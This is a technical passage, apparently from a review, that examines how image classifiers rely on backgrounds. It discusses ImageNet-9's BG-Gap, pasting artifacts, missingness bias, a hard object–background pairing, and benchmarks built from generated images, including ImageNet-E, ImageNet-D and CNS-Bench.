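The share of images fooled by at least one background can only grow as more backgrounds are tried. If each wrong background had a 1% chance of fooling a hypothetical network, independently of the others, testing more backgrounds would make the estimate of that average rate more precise without raising it. But the chance that at least one of n backgrounds succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which for the same network is 1% with one background, 63% with 100, and 99% with 450. With 3,600 independent tries, a success rate of about one in 1,700 per background would be enough to give an 87.5% chance of at least one success.

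The BG-Gap and the 87.5% therefore measure different things, and are not mild and severe versions of the same measurement. The BG-Gap estimates how accuracy changes when backgrounds are chosen at random, and it has a control for the effect of pasting. The 87.5% comes from searching a given collection for any background that makes the classifier misclassify the object, so a larger collection would give a higher figure. This search has no control for pasting, because Xiao and colleagues did not also search for the worst background from the object's own class. That would have shown how many foregrounds fail under the worst of many pastings even when the background suits them.

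Real backgrounds are far from independent, though, as the insect results show. For each background, Xiao and colleagues computed an attack success rate, the share of foregrounds from other classes that the network (a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L) assigned to the background's class. One background cut from an insect photograph made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. At least one insect background did so for 66.55% of them, so the others combined added only about 15 points. Most insect backgrounds have low rates, but a few are very effective. The other eight classes show the same pattern.

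The 52% is the more informative of the two results. It too is a maximum, since Xiao and colleagues picked the most misleading of many backgrounds, but it is averaged over many objects. If the foregrounds came from the test set, that one background was combined with 3,600 of them, so luck could hardly explain the rate. For this network, some backgrounds therefore override the object more often than not. The search did not test how such a background would affect a different network.

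### The public backgrounds challenge

Xiao and colleagues turned the test into a public challenge and released the images for it. Neither their paper nor Paul and Chen's sets out the exact rules, and Paul and Chen send readers to the online repository for them. They describe the task, rather loosely, as detecting whether an image's foreground is vulnerable. They list these challenge accuracies beside the BG-Gaps given above:

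| Network | BG-Gap | Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-m r101x3 | 4.57 points | 3.78% |
| ViT L-16 | 6.81 points | 20.02% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.3 points | 22.3% |

One network classifies over 76% of Mixed-Rand images correctly but has a challenge accuracy of 3.78%. Guessing would give 11%, so challenge accuracy can't be the ordinary share of images classified correctly. The scores fit a rule that counts a foreground as correct only if no background in the collection makes the network answer wrongly. Under that rule, challenge accuracy is 100% minus the share of foregrounds for which an adversarial search finds a background that fools the network, so the ResNet-50 fooled on 87.5% of foregrounds would score roughly 12.5%.

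Among the three networks, a smaller BG-Gap goes with lower challenge accuracy. BiT has the smallest gap and by far the lowest accuracy, and the ResNet-50 has the largest gap and the highest accuracy. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a small average loss of accuracy from random backgrounds does not guarantee a small loss from the worst background.

The result surprised Paul and Chen, who had found ViT stronger than ResNet on most other tests. They suggest that splitting the image into patches may limit how much fine local structure ViT can detect. Patches cannot fully explain the result, since BiT doesn't use them and did much worse.

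### One pairing for every classifier

Searching for the worst backgrounds separately for each network also makes scores hard to compare. The worst backgrounds for one network may not be the worst for another, so each network ends up with its own test set. A benchmark needs a fixed set of backgrounds that is difficult even for networks that weren't used to choose it.

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Karl Li tried to build a hard pairing of objects with backgrounds. Li took both from Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. There were eight object labels (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and eight background labels (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds). A pairing gives each object label a different background label, so if every truck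 goes on the sea, no other object does. There are 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible pairings. Mixed-Next is also a pairing, but it covers nine classes and is set by the order of a list instead of a search.

Li took 100 photographs for each label, which gave 800 objects and 800 backgrounds. Each background had to be a square crop with at least 90% of its pixels in one material and no annotated object inside it. Li scaled every object to a length of 134 pixels, centred it on a 224-pixel canvas, and placed it once on every kind of background, making 6,400 composites. Changing which objects are paired with which backgrounds leaves the objects, their size and position, and the backgrounds themselves unchanged.

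The classifiers were 40 ImageNet networks, each from a different design family, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. To split them into two halves, Li ranked them by accuracy, took them two at a time, and flipped a coin to decide which of the two went into which half. Li used one half to choose the pairing and the other only for testing.

Li compared the first half's accuracy on each of the 64 combinations of object and background with its accuracy on the same objects over flat grey, and chose the pairing with the lowest total as the hardest. This pairing puts cars on clouds, buses on concrete walls, dogs on sky, trucks on the sea, cats on grass, airplanes on buildings, horses on snow and trains on trees. The first half's accuracy on it was about 17 percentage points lower than on grey.

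On the photographs used for the choice, the other half of the classifiers averaged 49.8% over 200 random pairings and 42.4% on the hardest pairing. This 7.4-point drop has the same weakness as the 87.5%, because the hardest of 40,320 candidates will look harder than it is on the images used to pick it. Li's lower bound on the drop, which allows for the search, was only 1.3 points, less than the 3 points Li had set beforehand as the smallest drop worth counting.

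Li then drew 1,600 new photographs and kept the old pairing. Average accuracy fell from 50.3% over the random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest one, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. This time the bound needs no allowance for the search, because the search did not use the new photographs. The averages cover 14 of the 20 classifiers in the second half, those whose accuracy hardly changed when Li pasted objects back onto their own surroundings. On a third set of photographs, the drop was 7.1 points. The same 14 classifiers got 57.7% on the easiest pairing, 14 points more than on the hardest, although both pairings used the same objects and backgrounds.

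The choice of classifiers made little difference. When Li repeated the procedure with 200 other ways of dividing the 40 networks, the drops on the new photographs ranged from 5.8 to 7.6 points. Searching every pairing was not clearly better than trying 200 at random. Across all 20 classifiers in the second half, the hardest of the 200 random pairings gave a drop of 5.3 points and the hardest pairing overall gave 6.5, a difference within the uncertainty.

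The effect that carries over from one set of networks to another is thus real but modest, and it is concentrated in a few labels. On the new photographs, accuracy on airplanes was 22.9 points lower against buildings than against their random backgrounds. Airplanes are one of eight labels, so they account for about 2.9 of the 6.6 points. Trucks on the sea had the next largest drop, and both combinations were picked in all 200 divisions of the classifiers. Accuracy on cars was 1.8 points higher on clouds than on their random backgrounds. This can happen because the hardest pairing minimises total accuracy across all the labels, so one label may get a background that does it no harm.

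The 64 comparisons with a grey background used the first set of photographs and the half of the classifiers used to choose the misleading backgrounds. Compared with grey, accuracy on airplanes fell by 4.2 points on clouds and 5.5 on sky, but by 26.9 to 51.3 points on each of the other six backgrounds. Accuracy on dogs fell by at most 2.1 points on any background, perhaps partly because the scoring favours labels with many ImageNet classes when a network is unsure. No background raised accuracy on any label more than 1.3 points above grey. The nine-class ResNet-50, by contrast, was more accurate over a suitable background than over black. The crops used in this test, such as bare wall or open sea, contain little that could help a classifier.

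How rarely an object and a background appear together in COCO clearly doesn't predict which combinations are hard for the networks. They fail on airplanes placed against buildings, yet 37% of COCO's airplane photographs contain a building, perhaps because many show airports. Only 2% of its truck photographs contain the sea. Unfamiliar settings could still explain the failures, because the networks learned from ImageNet rather than COCO, and a distant building behind an airplane looks different from a façade that fills the frame.

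When Li excluded the labels for airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea, the hardest pairing of the remaining six labels lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on the second set of photographs and by 3.2 on the third. Both drops are reliably above zero but not reliably above the 3-point margin.

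## Whether pasted images test the background or the pasting

Almost all the accuracy losses described so far were measured on edited images. When a classifier fails on an airplane pasted in front of a building, the cause may be the building or the pasting, which can leave unnatural edges and colours and missing shadows. These side effects of editing, called artifacts, can be mistaken for an effect of the background.

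### What the editing adds and removes

GrabCut's mistakes can leave a pasted beetle without its legs or with a rim of leaf from its original photo. Seams and repeated stripes can also show around the beetle if it is smaller than the tiled patch that hides the new background's previous object.

The object may also not match its new background. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026), which pastes objects onto generated backgrounds, lists mismatched lighting directions, shadows and colour tones, as well as possible errors of scale or perspective. In ImageNet-9, a ladybug photographed up close may be pasted onto a riverbank photographed from a boat.

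Going by how Xiao and colleagues built the versions, the flaws fall as follows.

| What editing does to the image | ImageNet-9 versions affected |
|---|---|
| Roughens the outline or cuts off parts of the object | Only-FG and the three Mixed versions |
| Carries over traces of the old background | Only-FG and the three Mixed versions |
| Leaves parts of the object in the background | No-FG |
| Adds tiling seams and repeated stripes | Only-BG-T and the three Mixed versions |
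| Mismatches light, colour, shadow or scale | The three Mixed versions |
| Adds large black areas | Only-BG-B, No-FG and Only-FG |
| Reveals the size of the removed object | Only-BG-B, Only-BG-T, No-FG and, through their backgrounds, the three Mixed versions |

Some of these flaws can be remedied. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors (programs that locate objects as well as naming them), trims one pixel from the edge of each mask to remove the rim of old background. It also scales the object's brightness towards that of the new background, up to a limit, and blurs the object slightly. But all three steps alter the object, and swapping backgrounds was meant to leave its pixels unchanged.

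Software can also blend an object's edges into the new scene or adjust its colours with a trained network. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization* mentions both methods but tests neither. The researchers saw no gross artifacts in their composites at normal viewing size. This is weak reassurance, because a network may react to details people overlook.

*ForAug* (2025), which trains classifiers on recombined objects and backgrounds, found that accuracy held steady when the masks were too large and fell when they were too small. This suggests that cutting off part of an object does more harm than leaving a rim of its old background. But classifiers trained on composites may get used to the rims, so the result may not hold for ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

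### What Mixed-Same controls for

Xiao and colleagues leave the pasting artifacts in both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand and rely on the BG-Gap, the difference in accuracy between the two, to cancel their effect.

The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet loses 13.9 points between Original and Mixed-Same (96.2% to 82.3%), even though the new background comes from the same class. That loss is more than twice its BG-Gap of 6.0 points. All five ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested lose between 11.4 and 21.3 points from Original to Mixed-Same, in each case more than the network's BG-Gap. The five networks trained on IN-9L lose 6.4 to 10.5 points, in each case less than the network's BG-Gap.

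The 13.9-point drop can't all be attributed to pasting, because the background now comes from another photograph. A toucan may be placed in front of a lagoon and lose the branch it was perching on. If either change causes a classifier to make a mistake, the classifier is relying on the background, and the BG-Gap doesn't count that reliance.

The smaller losses of the IN-9L networks fit this reading. The lagoon should do little harm to a network with only nine labels, while rough edges should harm both groups. This evidence is only suggestive, because the groups also differ in their training photographs and in how researchers convert their predictions to nine classes.

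Pasting each cut-out back onto the tiled version of its own photograph would help to separate the effect of the pasting from that of the background. These images would contain GrabCut's errors and the tiling but keep the original light, scale and setting. A drop in accuracy from Original to this version would measure the effect of those artifacts, and a further drop to Mixed-Same would measure the effect of changing the photograph. None of the eight versions of ImageNet-9 is made this way.

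### A toy model of the control

The subtraction also depends on the artifacts costing both sets the same number of points. A small model shows how this can fail. Suppose that a classifier's chance of being right is

P(correct) = logistic(F + B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here F is the evidence from the foreground and B is the evidence from the background. The logistic function turns their sum into a probability. In this example, B is +1 when the background matches the object's class and −1 when it does not. F is 3 if the object is intact and 1.5 if pasting has cut off its legs and roughened its edges.

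| Object | Matching background | Mismatched background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, F = 3 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 points |
| Weakened by pasting, F = 1.5 | 92.4% | 62.2% | 30.2 points |

B is the same in both rows, so the classifier uses the background in the same way, yet the gap triples. The logistic curve is nearly flat close to 100% and steepest at 50%, so a contradictory background changes few answers when the classifier is almost certain of the object. Once pasting has weakened the object, the same contradiction changes many more answers. The same thing happens with the blurred cow on the beach, where the setting decides the answer because the animal is too blurred to do so.

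Pasting can also shrink the accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap is widest at F = 0, at 46.2 points. At F = −3, where the object is almost unrecognisable, accuracy is 11.9% on matching backgrounds and 1.8% on mismatched ones, and the gap is back to 10.1 points.

In this model, if the classifier ignores the background, B is zero and the two accuracies are equal, however badly the pasting damages the object. A BG-Gap well above zero is therefore good evidence that something about the background's class affects the answers. The size of the gap in points is much less informative, especially when comparing networks that handle pasted objects differently.

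Another way to measure the gap is to compare log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals F + B in this model. The difference between the log-odds of the two accuracies is therefore 2 in both rows of the table, because F cancels. The next table applies this calculation to four ResNet-50s from Xiao and colleagues.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
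|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 | 0.89 |
| IN-9L | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 0.37 |
| Only-FG | 47.6% | 35.9% | 11.8 | 0.49 |

The network trained on ImageNet has a much smaller gap than the one trained on IN-9L on either scale, so that conclusion holds. The comparison between Original and IN-9L depends on the scale. Four times as much training data seems to reduce the gap by 5.9 points, but in log-odds the gap is slightly larger with more data, by an amount barely outside sampling error. By the log-odds measure, the extra photographs made the network better at recognising objects but barely changed its use of backgrounds, which agrees with a separate experiment in which Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of data.

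Log-odds are no more correct a scale than percentage points. The log-odds model assumes that all photographs are equally hard and that networks never guess correctly by luck, and neither is true of real test sets. But if two networks swap ranks when the scale changes, their ranking is not a reliable finding.

The Only-FG network, in the last row of the table, trained on cut-out objects against black, so it should have had no chance to learn which surroundings go with which class. Yet its BG-Gap is twice the ImageNet network's in percentage points. In the toy model, poor accuracy on pasted images magnifies a weak background influence. This network does badly on pasted images in general, but there must still be some influence to magnify.

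### The size of the missing object

One cue the classifier may be using is the size of the object that the tiles cover. If insects tend to fill less of the frame than dogs, for example, a small tiled rectangle makes "insect" more likely.

The 23% accuracy that Xiao and colleagues attribute to this leak comes from the Only-FG network. With the objects removed, it scored 22.6% on tiled rectangles, 23.6% on black rectangles and 27.9% on black silhouettes. A network trained on Mixed-Rand, whose backgrounds also give no information about the label, scored only 14.6% on tiled rectangles and 15.3% on black ones. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this network had more trouble measuring object size during training, when the objects appeared on real photographs.

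Object size may not explain all of the 23%. Some of the training cut-outs presumably kept pieces of their old background, so the Only-FG network could have learned a little about leaves and water. Animals can also share the colours of their surroundings, so a network that has learned to recognise lizards may mistake a patch of rock for one. It is unclear, too, how this network would infer an object's size from a black rectangle, since black marked everything except the object in its training images.

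Xiao and colleagues give the leak as a reason for comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same rather than with Original. This comparison works for most artifacts, but it cannot fully remove this one. In Mixed-Same, the tiled patch behind the beetle covers another insect, so its size hints at the right class, whereas in Mixed-Rand it usually covers something else. Part of the BG-Gap may therefore come from the outline of an erased object, which is strictly background but not what people usually mean when they say a classifier relies on the scenery.

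### What black pixels do to a classifier

Black areas pose a different problem, because they can themselves affect a classifier's prediction. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scores 43.6% when tiles cover the objects and 34.0% when black rectangles do. Both versions hide the same pixels, so the 9.6-point difference comes from the fill. The same network scores 55.8% with black silhouettes, which show the object's shape and leave more of the background visible. One network's "accuracy on the background alone" can therefore range from 34% to 56%, depending on how the object is hidden.

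Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied what happens when researchers black out parts of an image to find out which parts matter. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16-by-16-pixel squares, blacked out more and more of them, and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. With a random half of the squares blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares.

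The ResNet-50 soon changed its answers even when the least relevant squares were removed first. Once a quarter of the image had been removed, its new answers were largely unrelated to the old ones, as measured by WordNet distance. Other fills, patch sizes and patch shapes led to similar conclusions. Jain and colleagues call the effect missingness bias, because whatever replaces the missing pixels biases the classifier towards particular answers.

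Maze, crossword puzzle and carton are all outside the 370 classes that make up ImageNet-9, so the damage from black pixels depends partly on the scoring. The rule that takes the single most probable class would mark these answers wrong, while the rule that adds class probabilities would ignore them. Black pixels may also sometimes help the classifier instead of hurting it. ImageNet-9 has one solid black area instead of a scatter of squares, and in the garden spider example a cover pushed the neighbouring patches of web towards the correct label.

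Black fill seems to matter less when the object stays visible. *How Far Is Too Far?* placed objects on plain black, plain white and random noise. Accuracy varied little among the three and was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. However, all three backgrounds are equally unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, so a penalty common to all of them would not show up in this comparison.

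Training on images with black areas reduces the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half the squares removed, it kept its original answers far more often. Similarly, on ImageNet-9, the network that Xiao and colleagues trained on images with black rectangles scored 54.3% on such images, against 34.0% for the one trained on whole photographs. Familiarity with the rectangles may also explain some of the gap between 14.41% and 3.83% in the old AlexNet results, because only one of the two AlexNets had been trained on images with them.

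Vision transformers can avoid black fill. They turn each square of an image into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position, and can process an image with some tokens missing. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the removed squares, and the predictions of a small transformer, ViT-S, mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class. ViT-S classified a flatworm image with parts missing as "flatworm" or "sea slug", while the ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) explains that convolutional networks can't do the same because their filters slide over an unbroken grid, so every position must contain something.

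Deleting tokens would improve a background-only test, but the square patches cannot follow the outline of a beetle's leg. The size leak would also remain, because the network could still infer the size of the hole from the positions of the remaining tokens. A transformer gets no benefit if the researcher feeds it ImageNet-9's black pixels instead of deleting tokens.

A remedy that takes less compute is to adjust the classifier's outputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) found that a linear correction of the classifier's raw scores was enough to reduce the bias in its experiments, though it warns that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

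### Pasting the object back where it came from

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* tests pasting directly with a compositing check. For each of 800 objects, Li made a second version of the original image by blending the cut-out object back over its own surroundings. Li left a classifier out of the main results for that set of photographs if its number of correct answers on the new versions differed by more than eight from its number on the originals.

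Of the 20 classifiers in the half that Li used for testing, 18 passed on the first set of photographs, 14 on the second and all 20 on a third. In six of the eight failures, the classifier gave more correct answers after the pasting, by 9 to 17 images. The extra round of cropping and resizing that the new versions went through may have contributed to this.

The check covers less than its name suggests, because it pastes the cut-out onto the original photograph, with the object still in it. If the mask has cut off a cat's ear, the ear is still visible in the photograph underneath, and if the mask has kept a rim of carpet, the rim lands on the same carpet. The light and scale also match. The check therefore measures the effect of the blending and the extra resizing, but not the effects of bad outlines, traces of the old background or mismatched light, which appear only when the background is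 different.

The net count also hides changes that cancel. These are some of Li's results on the first set of photographs:

| Classifier | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Net change | Images with any change of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-S24 | 15 | 22 | +7 | 53 | Passes |
| FBNetV3-D | 11 | 12 | +1 | 30 | Passes |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 4 | 13 | +9 | 24 | Fails |

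Pasting changed more than twice as many of PoolFormer's answers as of Wide ResNet's, yet PoolFormer passed and Wide ResNet failed. A limit on the number of changed answers would have been stricter and more relevant to the question. Chance can also affect which classifiers pass the limit on the net count. If about ten answers change at random in each direction, the net count has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and a classifier would fail about one time in twenty even if pasting had no effect on it on average. At that rate, about one failure out of 20 would be expected on the second set, but there were six.

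Pasting can also leave a classifier's answers unchanged but make them easier to overturn. In the toy model, suppose pasting lowers F from 5 to 4. On the object's own background, accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.3%, about three images in 800, and the classifier passes the check. On mismatched backgrounds, accuracy falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, and the gap between the two grows from 1.6 to 4.1 points. A check on familiar backgrounds is least sensitive to this damage for models that classify those images easily.

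None of this overturns Li's main finding about the hardest pairing, and the check did not produce that finding. The six classifiers that failed on the second set also had drops, of 5.4 to 9.9 points, and including them raises the average drop from 6.6 to 6.9 points.

Li also tested the edges, which the check could not do. Trimming every mask by one pixel changed the average drop from 6.6 to 6.8 points for the 14 classifiers that had passed. Blurring the masks with a standard deviation of two pixels changed the average drop from 6.5 to 6.2 points for all 20 classifiers, with the drop measured against the average over every combination of object and background. Both changes are within the uncertainty. If the drop came from a hard edge that stands out more against some backgrounds than others, a softer or slightly different edge should have changed it more.

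*How Far Is Too Far?* supports the same conclusion with a different design. It pasted ImageNet objects onto backgrounds from increasingly unrelated classes, measuring relatedness by how similarly a group of trained classifiers represents the two classes. Top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 points from the most related backgrounds to the least. The researchers excluded the drop from the original photographs to the best-matched composites, since scaling and inserting the object could have caused part of it. The decline among the composites persisted in all 35 models after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and for the particular object and background. It also persisted on a separate sample of 30,000 composites when they controlled for abrupt changes at the pasted edge.

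Edges are therefore an unlikely explanation for either result. Light, shadow and scale are harder to rule out in Li's case, because neither edit of the masks changes the light or shadows, and every object, from cat to train, has the same length in the frame. Sky and clouds give few clues to scale and catch no shadows, so an airplane pasted onto them can look right. The same airplane pasted in front of a building may be the wrong size for the windows and cast no shadow on the wall. These composites therefore can't show how much of the airplanes' large loss against buildings comes from the building itself rather than from this mismatch.

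## Tests that generate, edit or sort images instead of pasting

An object pasted onto a new background keeps the light, shadows and scale of its old one, and the checks described so far can't show how much that mismatch matters. Researchers have tried to avoid the problem in three ways: having an image generator repaint the surroundings, generating the whole picture from a written description, and sorting real photographs by their setting.

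| Method | What stays the same | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repainting the background | The object's pixels, size and position | The generator can add its own flaws and its own idea of a typical setting |
| Generating the whole image | The words that name the object | The object may change along with the setting, or fail to appear |
| Sorting real photographs | Nothing, but there is no editing | Each setting shows different objects |

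Most of the generators are diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from pictures. They can create a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, and a written prompt can steer the result.

### Repainting the surroundings

Xiaodan Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, used a diffusion model to repaint the backgrounds of 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals. They took the animals' outlines from the masks in ImageNet-S. They added a limited amount of noise to each photograph, to preserve its rough layout, and had the model remove the noise in 50 steps. After each step, they replaced the animal's area with the original animal plus a matching amount of noise. This kept the animal practically unchanged while the model fitted the new background around it.

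They could also steer each step. For busier or plainer backgrounds, they pushed the image towards a higher or lower total amplitude in its Fourier spectrum, which rises with the amount of pattern in an image. For adversarial backgrounds, they pushed it towards images that a separate classifier gets wrong. Another set used backgrounds from random ImageNet photographs. As a control, they added the noise and removed it without steering.

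The table gives some of their results, in percentage points of accuracy lost from the original photographs.

| Background | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered repainting (control) | 1.97 | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| Plainer | 7.30 | 7.10 | 3.75 |
| Busier | 13.35 | 10.71 | 4.86 |
| From a random photograph | 13.34 | 15.64 | 6.04 |
| Adversarial | 29.92 | 34.88 | 16.49 |
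| *Accuracy on the originals* | *92.69%* | *92.85%* | *96.42%* |

ResNet-50 loses only two points on the control, so the noising and denoising alone explain little of its other losses. But this control has the same weakness as Karl Li's compositing check, because the repainted background closely resembles the real one.

Xiao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet-b0 on ImageNet-9, so the two datasets can be compared directly. On ImageNet-9, the EfficientNet's BG-Gap was twice the ResNet's. On ImageNet-E, a random background also hurts the EfficientNet more, but the difference is smaller: its accuracy drops by 15.6 points, and the ResNet's by 13.3. Busier backgrounds hurt the ResNet more. Which network is hurt more, and by how much, therefore depends on how the researchers change the background.

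The ResNet's accuracy also drops less on ImageNet-E. It falls by 13.3 points on ImageNet-E's random backgrounds and by 19.9 from Original to Mixed-Rand in ImageNet-9, even though ImageNet-9 accepts any answer within the right broad class. Better masks and different photographs may each explain some of this. Li and colleagues also compared each dataset with ordinary ImageNet images using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features a network extracts from them. ImageNet-E's random-background images scored 15.57 and ImageNet-9's scored 34.99.

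The adversarial result is much milder than that of Xiao and colleagues, who searched for the worst backgrounds for one network and could fool it on 87.5% of foregrounds. ImageNet-E has only one adversarial background per animal, made to mislead a different classifier from the one being tested, so the 29.9-point drop measures how much the effect carries over from one model to another.

Adversarial training didn't shrink the background gap on ImageNet-9, and on ImageNet-E an adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 15.3 points of accuracy on random backgrounds, two more than the ordinary one. Li and colleagues also put the animals on leopard fur, which is direct evidence for a wrong answer because leopard is an ImageNet class. The ordinary network lost 35.5 points and the adversarially trained one lost 56.9.

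### Grading the cut-outs and ordering the backgrounds

ImageNet-BG uses the older method of pasting cut-out objects onto abstract backgrounds and real scenes, such as a beach. Its images can therefore have the same flaws as other composites. Piekarek and Szyc also gave each class a quality grade from "bad" to "very good", based on detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness, which makes it possible to see how much quality matters. The dataset has 434,121 images, including the unaltered ones.

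Averaging the 13 classifiers that Piekarek and Szyc tested gives these losses in points:

| Classes counted | Abstract backgrounds | Real backgrounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.2 | 16.1 | 4.9 |
| Only those graded "very good" | 6.1 | 11.3 | 5.2 |

Counting only the best classes reduces both losses by about five points but hardly changes the difference between them. One would expect this if poor cut-outs lower accuracy by about the same amount on any background and real scenery lowers it by another five points. Xiao and colleagues used the same reasoning when they subtracted Mixed-Rand accuracy from Mixed-Same accuracy.

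The grades are crude, though, because they apply to whole classes. The classes with low or middling grades include the bearskin, whose accuracy falls from 95.3% to 17.0% on real backgrounds, and the rugby ball, which falls from 95.6% to 15.4%. A bearskin without a guardsman's uniform, or a ball without players, may be hard to cut out well. But these are also the classes where one would most expect a network to rely on the surroundings. Leaving them out therefore removes some bad cut-outs and probably some real background reliance.

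Accuracy on some classes improves when the original background is removed. For hooks, it rises from 35.9% to 67.3% on abstract backgrounds, presumably because the original photographs contain other things that the classifier could label instead.

Random backgrounds mix plausible settings with absurd ones. Liao and Chen (ICCV 2025) instead choose backgrounds by how close they are in meaning to the object. Karl Li, in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, describes their method as one for analysts testing a model. Ordering backgrounds this way can show whether accuracy falls steadily as the setting becomes less suitable, as it did in *How Far Is Too Far?*.

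The result depends on how the researchers measure closeness. Their measure came from trained classifiers, so a background may count as distant partly because classifiers already treat it as distant.

### Generating the whole image, and keeping the failures

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text, with prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". It combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, and also with 47 textures and 32 materials. The light and shadows should suit the scene better than in a composite, but the object can change from one image to the next. CLIP's top answer for a plunger on a badminton court was "tennis racket". The court may have misled CLIP, or Stable Diffusion may have made the plunger look a little like a racket because of the court.

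One version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, correctly classified 95.79% of the generated pictures with varied backgrounds, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet's own test images. To make a harder test, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that four models all got wrong. The four were three versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. People then removed pictures that did not show the right object, leaving 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background.

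A ResNet-101 scored 12.38% on those 3,764 images, compared with 67.66% on ImageNet. This 55-point drop is weak evidence about the effect of backgrounds, because all the images come from the 4.2% of the background pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 had misclassified, and that selection alone could produce a drop nearly as large.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 95% of the pictures are easy, so that any model gets each one right 99% of the time. The other 5% are hard, for whatever reason, and any model gets each one right 20% of the time. Average accuracy is

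0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 95.05%

Now keep only the pictures that four models all get wrong. An easy picture survives with probability 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, and a hard one with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Practically every surviving picture is hard, so a fifth model that played no part in the choice scores about 20%. Its accuracy has fallen by 75 points, although nobody changed any background. (The example assumes that models fail independently on pictures of the same difficulty.)

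Zhang and colleagues' own results contain a real version of this control. They applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs the four models failed | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

Accuracy is even lower on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D, although they have their natural backgrounds. The comparison supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that failures on generated images carry over to new models as well as failures on real images do. It also means that the size of the drop on ImageNet-D cannot measure background reliance. CLIP's accuracy of 95.79% on the unfiltered images is a better guide to how it handles unusual settings in this generator's pictures, and it suggests that CLIP handles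 them well.

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 answer questions about pictures. The researchers gave them only two answers to choose from, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored highest, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These two models' scores are not comparable with those of the other models.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the same models on ImageNet-9, without saying which of its versions they used.

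| Model | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D, backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 74.84% | 9.80% |
| ResNet-152 | 83.41% | 13.79% |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.91% | 11.34% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 79.56% | 18.73% |

ResNet-152 does better than VGG-19 on ImageNet-9, ImageNet-D and ImageNet-BG, scoring 66.4% against 60.2% on ImageNet-BG's real backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/32, however, is five points behind DenseNet-161 on ImageNet-9 and seven points ahead on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues' choice of images for ImageNet-D doesn't obviously explain this, since three of the four models they used to choose them were versions of CLIP, which should have put CLIP ViT-B/32 at a disadvantage. CLIP may have learned from more varied pictures or may cope better with generated ones, but neither would be a difference in background reliance.

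### Changing the conditions gradually

A prompt either mentions snow or does not, but real snow can be light or heavy. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built a test in which the severity varies. For each ImageNet class and each condition, they trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights, which they could then apply weakly or strongly:

adjusted weights = original weights + s × adjustments

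Raising s makes the snow deeper. The starting noise stays the same, and the adjustments are off during the early steps of generation, when the model sets the layout, so the object keeps roughly the same shape and position.

A classifier's failure point for an image is the lowest value of s at which it misclassifies the image. Two classifiers with the same average accuracy may have very different failure points. For example, one may fail in light snow and the other only when snow hides the object. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking changed with the condition and its severity.

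The 14 conditions are types of weather and visual styles. Snow falls on a dog as well as on the ground behind it, so a drop in accuracy could come from the change to either one. The results therefore cannot be compared with ImageNet-9's, though the same method could change a background in steps.

CNS-Bench also shows that accuracy depends on how the classes are described to the image generator, even before any condition is applied. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of the pictures generated from plain prompts. After Dünkel and colleagues tuned the generator's text input to match ImageNet's photographs, accuracy rose to 74%.

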